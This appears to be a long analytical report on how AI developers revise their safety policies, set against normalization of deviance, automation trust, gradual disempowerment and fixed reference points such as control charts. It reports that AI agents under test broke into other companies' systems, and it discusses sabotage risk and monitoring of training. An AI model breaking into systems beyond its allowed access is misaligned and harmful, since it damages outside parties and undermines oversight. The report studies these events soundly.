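| OpenAI, August 2026 | Framework written mostly in 2023 | Rewrite under way; monitoring compulsory when training the most capable models | The old text no longer fits current systems | Agents broke into another company; a new model neared the highest risk level |

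The first row fits both readings. Anthropic disclosed that it missed its deadline and said the extra days produced better tests, which sounds like learning. But it responded to a three-day delay by adding three months to the interval, which gave a model twice as long to gain new abilities between full tests. The policy still required new tests after a large enough increase in computing power.

Anthropic made two other changes as it reached its own limits. Neither followed a competitor's move or new evidence that the old rule was too strict. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet one of its security standards, it narrowed the list of people that standard required it to stop. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing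 the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

NASA also changed its limit for O-ring erosion after the damage appeared. But Anthropic did more than NASA to replace what it removed. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although its policy did not require one, and version 3.0 of the policy added sabotage as a risk category.

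The test has weaknesses because companies write their own explanations and competition in AI never stops. If rivals release a major model every month, every revision will come within a month of a rival's release, whatever caused it. Researchers would need to check whether revisions cluster around such releases more than expected by chance. They should also have readers judge whether each change loosens or tightens a policy without seeing its date or the company's explanation.

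### Clauses about competitors

The clauses about competitors fit the normalization prediction best. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version required only that a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a competitor clause in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic built a distinction between its own duties and the industry's into the structure of its policy.

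*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions in OpenAI's clause. The company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Suppose its safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases a model whose safeguards block 80. If the last condition means more protective than the rival, it would let OpenAI drop to any number above 80, and lower still if the rival later dropped to 60. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it.

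### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) dropped this pledge and instead commits the company to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has the risk under control, but Anthropic does not yet match them.

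The policy requires no delay in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under the old pledge, the company had to show that its safeguards were adequate before going ahead, but it may now proceed when it lacks evidence about its rivals. Anthropic later revised the policy to clarify that it may still choose to pause.

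Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was anticipating competitors' moves rather than responding to one. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

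Anthropic's other reasons were things it could only have learned by trying to follow its policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also cited the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable national attackers was "currently not possible".

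Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and stopped, which it thought would let others take the lead. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitment without the new transparency.

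Critics object that the earlier pledge had seemed firm. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls that Anthropic employees never described it as depending on what other companies did. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. The footnote shows that the pledge always had an exception, but people outside the company may not have understood this, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was firm.

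The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating the risk, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic also sets public safety goals and keeps an archive of those it has completed or changed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met one of these goals, an automated way of finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

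Version 3.0 is therefore a poor match for normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. NASA's engineers convinced themselves that flying with damaged seals was safe, whereas Anthropic's policy allows the company to report that the risk is high and go ahead anyway. That is closer to what the trading firms did when they bought faster computers because their rivals had. Normalization could still follow if staff and the public get used to reading that the risk is high and then seeing the next model released.

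### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

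OpenAI went further on 18 August. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also made constant monitoring compulsory for such training on its most capable models, which requires about 20 per cent more computing. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, "as long as it takes".

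This is good evidence of learning, because burdensome restrictions followed new safety information. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons for urgency. Staff who wanted to continue had to show that they were ready, as those who wanted to proceed should have had to do on the eve of the Challenger launch.

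But OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model behind the break-in, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Its reaction is also little evidence of how it treats weaker warnings, since a break-in at another company is hard to call normal. NASA, too, stopped flights when a danger was plain, but it mishandled ambiguous signs of trouble that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

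The old rule deserves part of the credit for the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level, though it stopped only some of the work. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards the model needed. By then the company was already rewriting the framework that contained the commitment.

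Anthropic responded differently after finding that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. In mid-August it published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Six months earlier, Version 3.0 had dropped the old policy's references to cyber operations without explanation.

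### Changes since October 2026

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its security was not ready. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, denied that an incident caused the delay, and the company has not attributed it to a competitor's move. The test has no category for a company that tightens its practice unprompted.

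Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Version 3.0 has a similar division between what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down and proposes legislation to bring that about.

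METR, which now assesses Anthropic's models from outside, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Version 3.0 had set its research threshold at double the pace of progress. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic's models came close to that higher threshold within nine months. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market listing.

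OpenAI's rewrite will be a clearer case for the test. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this was in progress. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Once the text is finished, readers can check whether it keeps the commitment to pause at the Critical level and whether it narrows or broadens the 2025 clause on competitors.

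## Whether growing delegation is deviance or earned trust

A company that loosens a safety limit may be drifting into unsafe practice, or it may have found that the limit was wrong. The same uncertainty arises whenever an organization lets a machine make more decisions than before. Many machines that people now use without worry took over their work in steps, and most of those steps look sensible in retrospect.

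### Trust that follows the evidence

Lifts used to carry an attendant who worked the controls and the doors. A passenger from 1920 in a lift without one might have thought, correctly, that somebody had removed a safeguard, but the lift would still have been safe. Autopilots took over more of the flight as engineers and regulators gained experience with them. Regulators approve a medical device for a stated use, and a manufacturer that wants to market it for a wider use generally has to supply evidence for that use.

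Even in these fields, a series of steps can hide how much has changed overall. The US Food and Drug Administration clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in a similar way.

Whether such reliance is wise depends on how well people's trust is calibrated, meaning how closely it matches what the machine can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers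 that could have helped them.

Lee and See take their terms for these mistakes from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse means relying on a machine where the assumptions behind it do not hold, and disuse means rejecting a machine that could have done the job.

Trust that matches a system's average accuracy can still be wrong for each type of case. Suppose the imaginary refund software handles 1,000 claims a week and gets 15 wrong: 3 of the 900 with typed receipts and 12 of the 100 with photographed receipts. A manager who knows only the overall error rate of 1.5 per cent will trust the software too much with photographs and too little with typed receipts. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks functional specificity, because it does not distinguish between the system's functions. If clerks read only the photographed claims, they will review a tenth of all claims and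 four-fifths of the mistakes.

Disuse causes errors that rarely appear in any record. If clerks get 18 of the 900 typed claims wrong, a firm that waits another year for more evidence accepts about 780 extra wrong decisions. Nobody will investigate them, because clerks have always made mistakes at that rate, and someone who worries only about drift will miss them.

People who readily trust machines are not always careless, either. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 19 per cent.

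Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An overworked reviewer may approve an AI agent's code without trusting the agent. Growing delegation is therefore weak evidence that trust has grown, and even weaker evidence that the AI has earned it.

People can trust a machine because of its past performance, how it works, or what its designers intended it to do. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Trust in AI rests mostly on performance because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, evaluators cannot yet verify that whatever makes a system behave safely in tests will also make it behave safely in use.

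### Gradual Disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. In their view, this could happen even if every organization trusted software with a decision only once the software had become better than people at making it.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
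2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
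6. If all the systems slip together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about unintended influence. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because companies need workers. Governments similarly need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and to avoid angering them too much.

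Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their people, as a partial test of this claim. Norway is one exception, with large oil revenues and a lasting democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens. But Norway still needs people to staff its offices, courts and army, so its case doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer did.

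Competition drives the process, much as it did in share trading. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so human skill may decline before the machines are ready.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and economic growth would hide the change. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy on paper.

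Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice their loss of influence and try to stop it, the remedies can undermine each other. For example, a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income repairs household budgets. But it then depends on AI companies for its revenue while its citizens depend on it for theirs, so voters lose some of their influence over the state. They also admit that researchers lack external reference points for measuring how well such large systems serve people. Shifting baselines would make this harder to measure, since each generation would judge its influence by how much it had growing up.

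The paper is an argument about incentives and does not measure a loss of influence that has already happened. Some research has begun to look for early signs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with AI and connects them to the larger scenario. If people working with AI produce work that reflects their own values less well but still outcompete people working alone, more and more of the economy's output could move away from what people value.

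### Would people put up with it?

The fullest published objection comes from Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios treat technology as the main force pushing society along, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects conflict, organized opposition and differences between countries, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. He adds that beliefs about AI matter whether or not they are true, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

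Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who devote a section to why checks and balances might fail, though they say much less about strikes, new parties or public refusal. He uses history to suggest possibilities, not to predict outcomes, and he does not show that opposition would win. His argument is not reassuring either, because he thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social upheaval.

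The cases of aviation and trading suggest that opposition works better when opponents can defend a rule that binds all competitors. Pilots' unions could fight single-pilot cruising through one regulator whose rule bound every European airline. Investors who disliked high-speed trading could use the slower exchange IEX, but most trading stayed elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that countries also compete, and that a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind others.

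A more radical objection is that humanity never controlled its economies and cultures, so it has no control to lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) mention this view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, and their definition of control helps to answer it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It always belongs to someone in particular, at a given level, and it comes in degrees. The refund clerks lose control over individual claims when software decides them, while the firm may gain control over how consistently it pays. A loss at a lower level therefore need not mean a loss higher up. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that many losses at lower levels would add up to one at the top.

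### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and people to stay in charge of it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

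Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on separating the stages by which a technology spreads. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. Most of the social effect comes with diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. They also expect a growing part of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI.

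Radiology so far fits their view. About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton made the remark.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan still expects AI to take decades to change the economy in useful ways, because so many things have to go right after a model becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

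Some evidence on coding agents suggests faster change. Anthropic rates Claude as leading far more of its research than it did in early 2026, and people review a smaller share of the code at the software company that told staff to double their output. Staff at both technology companies can test code before relying on it, so their experience may reveal little about hospitals or courts. Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly consequential tasks separately for this reason.

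Their expectation that people will stay in control is more open to doubt than their timetable. A person supervising AI controls it only if she can tell when it is wrong, and the studies of pilots, doctors and programmers suggest that this ability can weaken without practice. One commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* doubts whether a world in which human chief executives defer many of their decisions to AI would be normal.

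Both camps think change may be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would give institutions time to adapt, while Kulveit and colleagues think it would give people no obvious moment to object. Who is right depends on whether people correct mistakes as fast as they hand over decisions, and that could vary by trade.

### Drifts that nobody counts

Suppose 1,000 organizations each relax a safety standard over ten years, and 20 of them have a disaster. Investigators examine those 20, find a relaxed standard in every one and write a persuasive report. Because nobody examines the other 980, readers cannot learn from the report that the chance of disaster was 2 per cent. They also cannot tell whether relaxing the standard made any difference, because that depends on how often disaster struck organizations that kept theirs.

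Most diagnoses of drift rely on cases that ended in failure. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organizations that have not failed seldom release comparable records. These cases therefore cannot show how often drift ends badly.

It does not show that the 980 decided well. Some of them will have relaxed a standard that was too strict, and others will have been lucky, as NASA was for 24 flights. Examples of earned trust are also selected by outcome. Lifts and autopilots come to mind because they worked out, and people have mostly forgotten the machines that did not. A fair test of a decision should use only what people knew, or could have found out, before they saw the outcome.

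### Deviance from what?

The word "deviance" implies a departure from an earlier norm. NASA had such a norm, since its engineers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. Nobody has established how many of a coding agent's actions a person ought to read, so a user who stops reading them may not have deviated from anything.

Barkett and colleagues think that the lack of a mature norm adds to the danger, because whatever the industry does then becomes the norm, including practices that would otherwise look deviant. This is plausible, but if a company is said to be drifting both when it breaks a norm and when it has no norm to break, no observation could count against the claim that it is drifting.

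New technology is usually subject to more norms than it seems. A company may have written its own limits, as AI developers have. It can compare the machine with the people who did the work before. People can also check whether a safeguard still serves its purpose. An approval prompt exists so that someone will stop a harmful action, and it fails once nobody reads it, whether or not a rule requires reading it. Where none of these standards applies, "drift" is a better word than "deviance", since a practice can change gradually without breaking a norm.

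Earlier norms can also be mistaken. American regulators had good reason to drop the rule requiring airliners above a certain weight to carry a flight engineer.

### Four questions

The evidence so far suggests four questions to ask before a machine takes on more.

One way to tell earned trust from deviance is to ask whether anyone set the standard before seeing the results. NASA set its limit for O-ring erosion only after it had found erosion. People may have good reason to change a standard later, but they should be able to give a reason other than the result that violated it.

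Evidence from earlier steps may not cover the next one. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successful releases of AI as precedent rather than proof, and requiring separate evidence of safety for each more capable generation. Lee and See's point about specificity also applies, because a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

An organization that can easily reverse a step in delegation may reasonably take it on less evidence, provided it has decided in advance what would make it go back.

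Lee and See assume in their definition of trust that whoever trusts the machine also stands to lose from its errors. In Robodebt, a department trusted the software, but welfare recipients were harmed by the software's mistakes. An organization that doesn't suffer from the errors itself gets little of the feedback that would correct its trust.

| Case | Did a standard come first? | Did evidence cover the next step? | Could people undo it? | Who bore the errors? |
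|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's O-rings | Yes, but reviewers replaced it after damage | No, no flight had been so cold | Yes, by halting flights | The crew |
| Columbia's foam | Yes, but reviewers judged by past flights | Weakly; the estimate left out known losses | Yes, by halting flights | The crew |
| Two-pilot jets, 1981 | Yes, in certification rules | Yes, about fifteen years of such flights | Only at great cost | Passengers and crews |
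| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Yes, but Boeing kept an old hazard rating | No, the system had grown | Yes, with new software | Passengers and crews |
| One pilot in the cruise | Yes, as safe as two | No, so EASA held back | Not applicable | Nobody yet |
| Algorithmic trading | None for the market as a whole | For calm days only | Hardly | Trading firms and investors |
| Robodebt | Yes, in law | No, few clients had steady incomes | The debts, but not all the harm | Welfare recipients |
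| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, a harsh reading of the law | No, a missing receipt did not prove fraud | Slowly, through compensation | Parents |
| AI coding agents | Rarely | For similar tasks, not for new access | The setting, but not every action | Users and sometimes outsiders |

The move to two-pilot jets looks most like earned trust, even though airlines could not easily have reversed it. The evidence came from the same kind of flying, and the pilots whose union accepted the decision would share the consequences. Columbia's standard was also set in advance, but reviewers had stopped applying it. Trading is a mixed case, partly because each firm could judge its own software and nobody was accountable for the market as a whole.

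Robodebt does badly on almost every question, even though it was introduced all at once. The test therefore identifies poorly supported delegation, whether or not it arose through drift. It also depends on honest answers. A company can set a lenient standard in advance and then easily meet it.

For AI agents, the answer depends on the action. Suppose a firm decides in advance that an agent may work unwatched if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its actions do harm. By the 3/n rule, the firm needs about 3,000 harmless actions to support this. About 0.8 per cent of the actions Anthropic studied were irreversible. At that rate, 24 of the firm's 3,000 actions would be irreversible. Even if all 24 were harmless, the failure rate for irreversible actions could still be as high as 11.7 per cent, the same bound that applied to the shuttle after 24 safe flights. The firm would have good grounds to stop approving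 the reversible actions but almost no grounds to stop approving the irreversible ones, and a person can read 24 prompts carefully.

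## Fixed reference points as a countermeasure

A firm that decides in advance how much harm it will accept from an AI agent can still revise that decision when the results are disappointing. A fixed reference point is a limit or record set in advance that people under pressure to proceed cannot easily change. Fisheries managers, aircraft regulators and factory engineers have used such points for decades, with mixed success.

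### A floor under a fish stock

Fisheries scientists often measure a stock against an estimate of its size with no fishing. This gives them a baseline for the original abundance even when nobody alive remembers it. Managers then choose reference points, often as shares of the unfished size, including a target they aim for and a limit they want the stock to stay above. A harvest control rule sets out in advance how much boats may catch at each stock size.

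*Harvest Control Rules* (2016), a briefing by the American charity Pew, lists four kinds of rule. A constant rule keeps fishing at the same level whatever the stock's size. A threshold rule changes that level at one stock size. As the stock shrinks, a step rule lowers fishing in several jumps and a sliding rule lowers it gradually.

A fish stock that would weigh 100,000 tonnes without fishing might have a target of 40,000 tonnes and a limit of 20,000. At the target, boats may take 10 per cent of the fish each year, and under a sliding rule that share shrinks as the stock does, reaching zero at the limit. If the stock falls to 30,000 tonnes, boats may take 5 per cent, so the catch drops from 4,000 tonnes to 1,500 without anyone having to persuade a meeting that the decline is serious enough to act on.

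The international quota for southern bluefin tuna is tied to a fixed reference point, the stock's unfished size. According to Pew's *Case Studies of Harvest Strategies in Global Fisheries* (2016), managers set the quota for three years at a time from an aerial survey of young fish and the catch rates of longline boats. They chose a rule that would give the stock at least a 70 per cent chance of recovering to 20 per cent of its unfished size. Once it did, 20 per cent was to become the lower limit, and managers would adopt a higher target, then estimated at 24 per cent. People who had known only the depleted stock might otherwise have treated 20 per cent as a full recovery.

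Managers do not always obey such limits. In the Northeast Atlantic, scientists advise a catch of zero when a stock is below its limit and cannot recover in the short term, but managers rarely follow this advice. One likely reason is that nets catch several species together, so a zero catch for one could close the fishery for the others. In the US, a 2007 amendment to fisheries law bars regional councils from setting annual catch limits above the level their scientific advisers recommend. A limited search found no worldwide figure for how often managers follow their own harvest rules.

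### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers, rates each possible failure by its effect and gives a maximum probability for each rating.

| Rating | Effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
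| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious harm to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that faulty aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways and gave each an equal share of that limit. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982, and the values have not changed.

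No manufacturer can demonstrate this figure by flying, because the 3/n rule would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 40,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1 in 1.6 billion. The calculation is wrong if one cause, such as a power cut, can disable both computers.

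The FAA therefore does not accept a calculated probability alone. It also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. At NASA, by contrast, engineers observed damage to the O-rings and then used calculations to justify accepting it.

Boeing's "major" rating for an unwanted activation of MCAS shows a weak point in the scheme. The limits stayed fixed, but the rating applied the wrong one to the design. It allowed a probability 10,000 times higher than the limit for a catastrophic failure, and the ban on single failures did not apply. Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance accordingly puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the expected speed of pilots' responses, which Boeing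 had misjudged.

### An alarm that adds up small shortfalls

A factory that fills bags of flour might weigh a few bags every hour and plot the average on a control chart. Engineers first measure how much the averages vary while the machine is working properly, and use that variation to set limits on the chart. When a point falls outside the limits, they look for a cause. This basic version, called a Shewhart chart, can miss a slow drift because each average may still fall within the limits.

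A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from a fixed value. Maghsoodloo (2013) explains in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* that its main use is to detect gradual shifts. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the running total of deviations from an average of 50 stays near zero for seven groups of measurements, then starts climbing at the eighth, when the process average rises.

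In the version that JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* sets out for users of a statistics program, the total starts at zero, small deviations do not count, and the alarm rings when the total passes a chosen level. The same method can monitor the company whose review of its software's decisions falls by 5 per cent a quarter:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (reference − observed) − k)

S_t is the running total after quarter t, and "observed" is the percentage of decisions that people reviewed. The allowance k is 2.5 percentage points, so smaller shortfalls do not add to the total. The alarm triggers when S_t exceeds 20.

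With the reference fixed at 100 per cent, the first quarter adds 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to the total. The second adds 9.75 − 2.5 = 7.25, which brings the total to 9.75. The third adds 14.26 − 2.5 = 11.76, which brings it to 21.5 and sets off the alarm. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company instead resets the reference every quarter to the previous quarter's level.

| Quarter | Share reviewed | S with the reference fixed at 100% | S with the reference reset each quarter |
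|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 21.5, alarm rings | 6.8 |
| 8 | 66.3% | Still ringing | 13.7 |
| 14 | 48.8% | Still ringing | 16.2 |
| 20 | 35.8% | Still ringing | 14.2 |
| 33 | 18.4% | Still ringing | 0 |

With resetting, the total peaks at about 16 and never triggers the alarm. Each cut is 5 per cent of a shrinking share, so from quarter 15 the cuts are smaller than 2.5 points and the total begins to fall. By quarter 33 it is back at zero, as it would be for a healthy process, even though people review less than a fifth of the decisions.

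The simpler alarm, which compared each quarter with the start, also rang in quarter three. The cumulative sum is better at catching a small, persistent shortfall. If review dropped to 94 per cent and stayed there, an alarm set at 10 per cent would never ring, but the cumulative sum would grow by 3.5 points a quarter and trigger its alarm in the sixth.

A lower alarm level catches drift sooner but also causes more false alarms, for example when a few staff are on holiday, and people who hear many false alarms may stop responding.

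### What a firm could fix when it delegates

An alarm on the refund desk would need a reference of 100 per cent of claims read by people, and somebody has to record that figure while clerks still read every claim. The record should include the date, which claims people decide and which the software decides, who authorized this arrangement, and how often people and the software each make mistakes on the same sample of claims. If the head of refunds wants to cut the monthly check from fifty claims to twenty, she would then have to compare her proposal with an entry showing that people once read about 4,000.

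Permission to delegate can also expire. Suppose the software may settle claims under £200 by itself for twelve months, after which clerks take over again unless the directors renew the permission. The manager who wants to continue must then make the case for it, whereas under an open-ended permission anyone with doubts would have to argue for stopping.

Renewal can easily become a formality, as it did when NASA's project manager waived the launch constraint before each flight up to Challenger. The directors could guard against this by requiring evidence gathered since the last renewal. With fifty checks a month, a year in which all 600 claims were right would support an error rate below 1 in 200 under the 3/n rule. With twenty checks a month, a year without errors would only support a rate below 1 in 80. Cutting the checks from fifty to twenty would thus weaken the case for the next renewal,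 which gives the manager a reason to keep checking.

Each further step needs its own evidence. Before the software takes on claims between £50 and £200, clerks could decide several hundred of them without seeing its answers, and the firm could compare their decisions with the software's. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same principle to AI developers. They also want the power to halt a release held by people who do not report to those who want to ship it.

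Two of their other proposals take little effort. Before a release, staff would write out a plausible chain of decisions that ends in failure, which would force them to state the risks they are accepting. Managers would also have to answer safety objections in writing. The Challenger investigators found no reply to Leon Ray's warnings about the booster joint.

Drills in working without the system keep staff in practice and measure how hard it would be to go back to manual decisions. The refund desk needs ten clerks to decide its 200 daily claims by hand. If only four are left, the directors will see from a one-day drill that an outage would add 120 claims to the backlog every day. They can then hire six more clerks or openly accept that the desk depends on the software.

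The firm could also let an outsider control the stopping rule. An insurer might require the firm to stop settling claims with the software if monthly checks find more than a stated number of errors. During the crash of May 2010, the futures exchange's automatic five-second halt worked partly because no trading firm could veto it. But an outsider who relies on the firm's figures can act only on problems the firm reports.

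### The rules for AI in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

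The Act's oversight article sets no minimum share of decisions that a person must examine, apart from a two-person check for some biometric systems. An office could therefore comply on paper while its staff reviewed fewer and fewer decisions. The Act would probably cover a trained risk model like the one the Dutch benefits office used. It might not cover Robodebt's income averaging, because the EU's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote.

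These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. The law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

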